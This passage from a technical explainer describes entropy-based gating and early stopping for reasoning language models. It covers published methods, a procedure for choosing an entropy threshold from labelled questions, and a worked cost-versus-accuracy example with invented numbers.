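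The last row shows that the larger model could have low entropy before it was ready to answer. After its reasoning stopped, it normally kept working on the problem in its written response. When Yan and colleagues made it answer immediately, its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 17.2%.

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) averaged entropy over an entire first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens, and let the model continue for up to three more rounds only if the average was high. On AIME problems and GPQA, they report savings of roughly 25% to 50% for two GPT-OSS models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method doesn't suit Llama 3.3 70B, which lacks the reinforcement learning that modern reasoning models receive, because its average entropy on GPQA was almost the same for right answers (0.242 bits) as for wrong ones (0.255 bits).

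Only one of these methods uses the entropy of exactly one token. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) temporarily adds the marker that ends the model's reasoning and measures the entropy of the token that would come next, which may start a sentence rather than give an answer. The method stops the reasoning once this entropy no longer changes much, whether it is high or low. The entropy started high, fell and then levelled off as the model reasoned. It tracked the model's accuracy more clearly than the entropy of tokens within the reasoning did.

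Early stopping has an advantage over gating for models that can't answer without reasoning. But it requires interrupting the reasoning, adding text and reading the token probabilities, so it is mainly practical with open models.

### Setting a threshold from labelled questions

For gating by answer entropy, the threshold should depend on how much reasoning helps, not just on whether the direct answer is right. If the model lacks a fact, it may have high entropy and still be wrong after a long chain of thought. Reasoning on that question costs tokens and gains nothing. A developer can set the threshold as follows:

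1. Collect labelled questions similar to those the model will face.
2. For each question, record the entropy of the direct answer, whether that answer is right, whether the answer after reasoning is right, and how many tokens the reasoning took.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the accuracy and cost if the model reasoned only on questions with higher entropy.
4. Choose the cheapest threshold that keeps accuracy within an acceptable distance of always reasoning.
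5. Check the result on labelled questions that played no part in the choice.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues followed a similar procedure, using 10% of their questions, or about 1,000, to choose the threshold and the rest to test it. They repeated this with 100 random divisions. Smaller samples can give misleading results. Suppose that, in a sample of 300 questions, a threshold makes the model skip reasoning on five questions where reasoning would have corrected a wrong answer and two where it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The net loss is three questions, or 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.9. The true loss could easily be zero or more than two points.

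Sharma and Chopra set their threshold at the average entropy of right answers and suggest that 5 to 10 examples are enough, which seems optimistic. For their Qwen3 model on GPQA, right answers averaged 0.403 bits with a standard deviation of 0.215, and wrong answers averaged 0.558 bits. With eight right answers, the standard error of their average is 0.076 bits, about half the gap between the two groups. A sample this small may still produce a usable threshold, but another sample could give a noticeably different one.

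Without labelled questions, a developer can still control how often the model reasons. For the model to reason on about 30% of questions, the program can record past entropies and set the threshold so that 30% of them are above it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested a version that updated the threshold after every question. Its results were similar to those with a threshold based on the whole set, though less stable for the Qwen models. This method can't guarantee any particular accuracy.

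A threshold may not carry over to another model or task. Yan and colleagues used 0.15 for their smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one on most benchmarks, but changed these to 0.2 and 0.15 for one set of competition problems. For answer entropy, changing the prompt, the temperature or the number of options is also a reason to reset the threshold.

### A worked example of cost and accuracy

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 1,000 labelled multiple-choice questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning. The developer groups the questions by the option entropy of the direct answer.

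| Option entropy (nats) | Questions | Right when direct | Right after reasoning | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 400 | 380 | 382 | 300 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 172 | 500 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 800 |
| Above 1.2 | 200 | 50 | 110 | 1,200 |

Always reasoning gets 814 questions right and costs 620,000 tokens. With a threshold of 0.1, the model keeps its direct answers in the first row and reasons on the other 600 questions. It then gets 380 + 172 + 150 + 110 = 812 right. The other thresholds work in the same way:

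| Policy | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 81.4% | 620,000 | 0% |
| Reason above 0.1 nats | 81.2% | 500,000 | 19% |
| Reason above 0.5 nats | 80.0% | 400,000 | 35% |
| Reason above 1.2 nats | 75.0% | 240,000 | 61% |
| Never reason | 69.0% | 0 | 100% |

The totals leave out the direct answers, which add only about 1,000 tokens. If the developer accepts an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point, the best threshold is 0.1. At that threshold, the model skips reasoning on 40% of the questions but saves only 19% of the tokens, because those questions have the shortest chains of thought. Skipping reasoning on the same number of questions chosen at random would give an expected accuracy of 76.4%, which is 4.8 points lower than choosing them by entropy.

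The developer can also compare how many tokens each additional right answer takes. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 uses 100,000 more tokens and gains 12 right answers, or about 8,300 tokens each. Removing the threshold uses another 120,000 tokens and gains two more, or 60,000 tokens each. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each additional right answer costs about 8 cents in the first case and 60 cents in the second.

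In this example, reasoning uses 4,000 tokens per additional right answer on the questions with the highest entropy, compared with 3,200 on those between 0.5 and 1.2 nats. The highest-entropy group takes more because its chains are longer and 90 of its 200 answers are still wrong after reasoning. A developer with a very tight token limit should therefore use reasoning on the middle group first, which isn't possible with a single entropy threshold.
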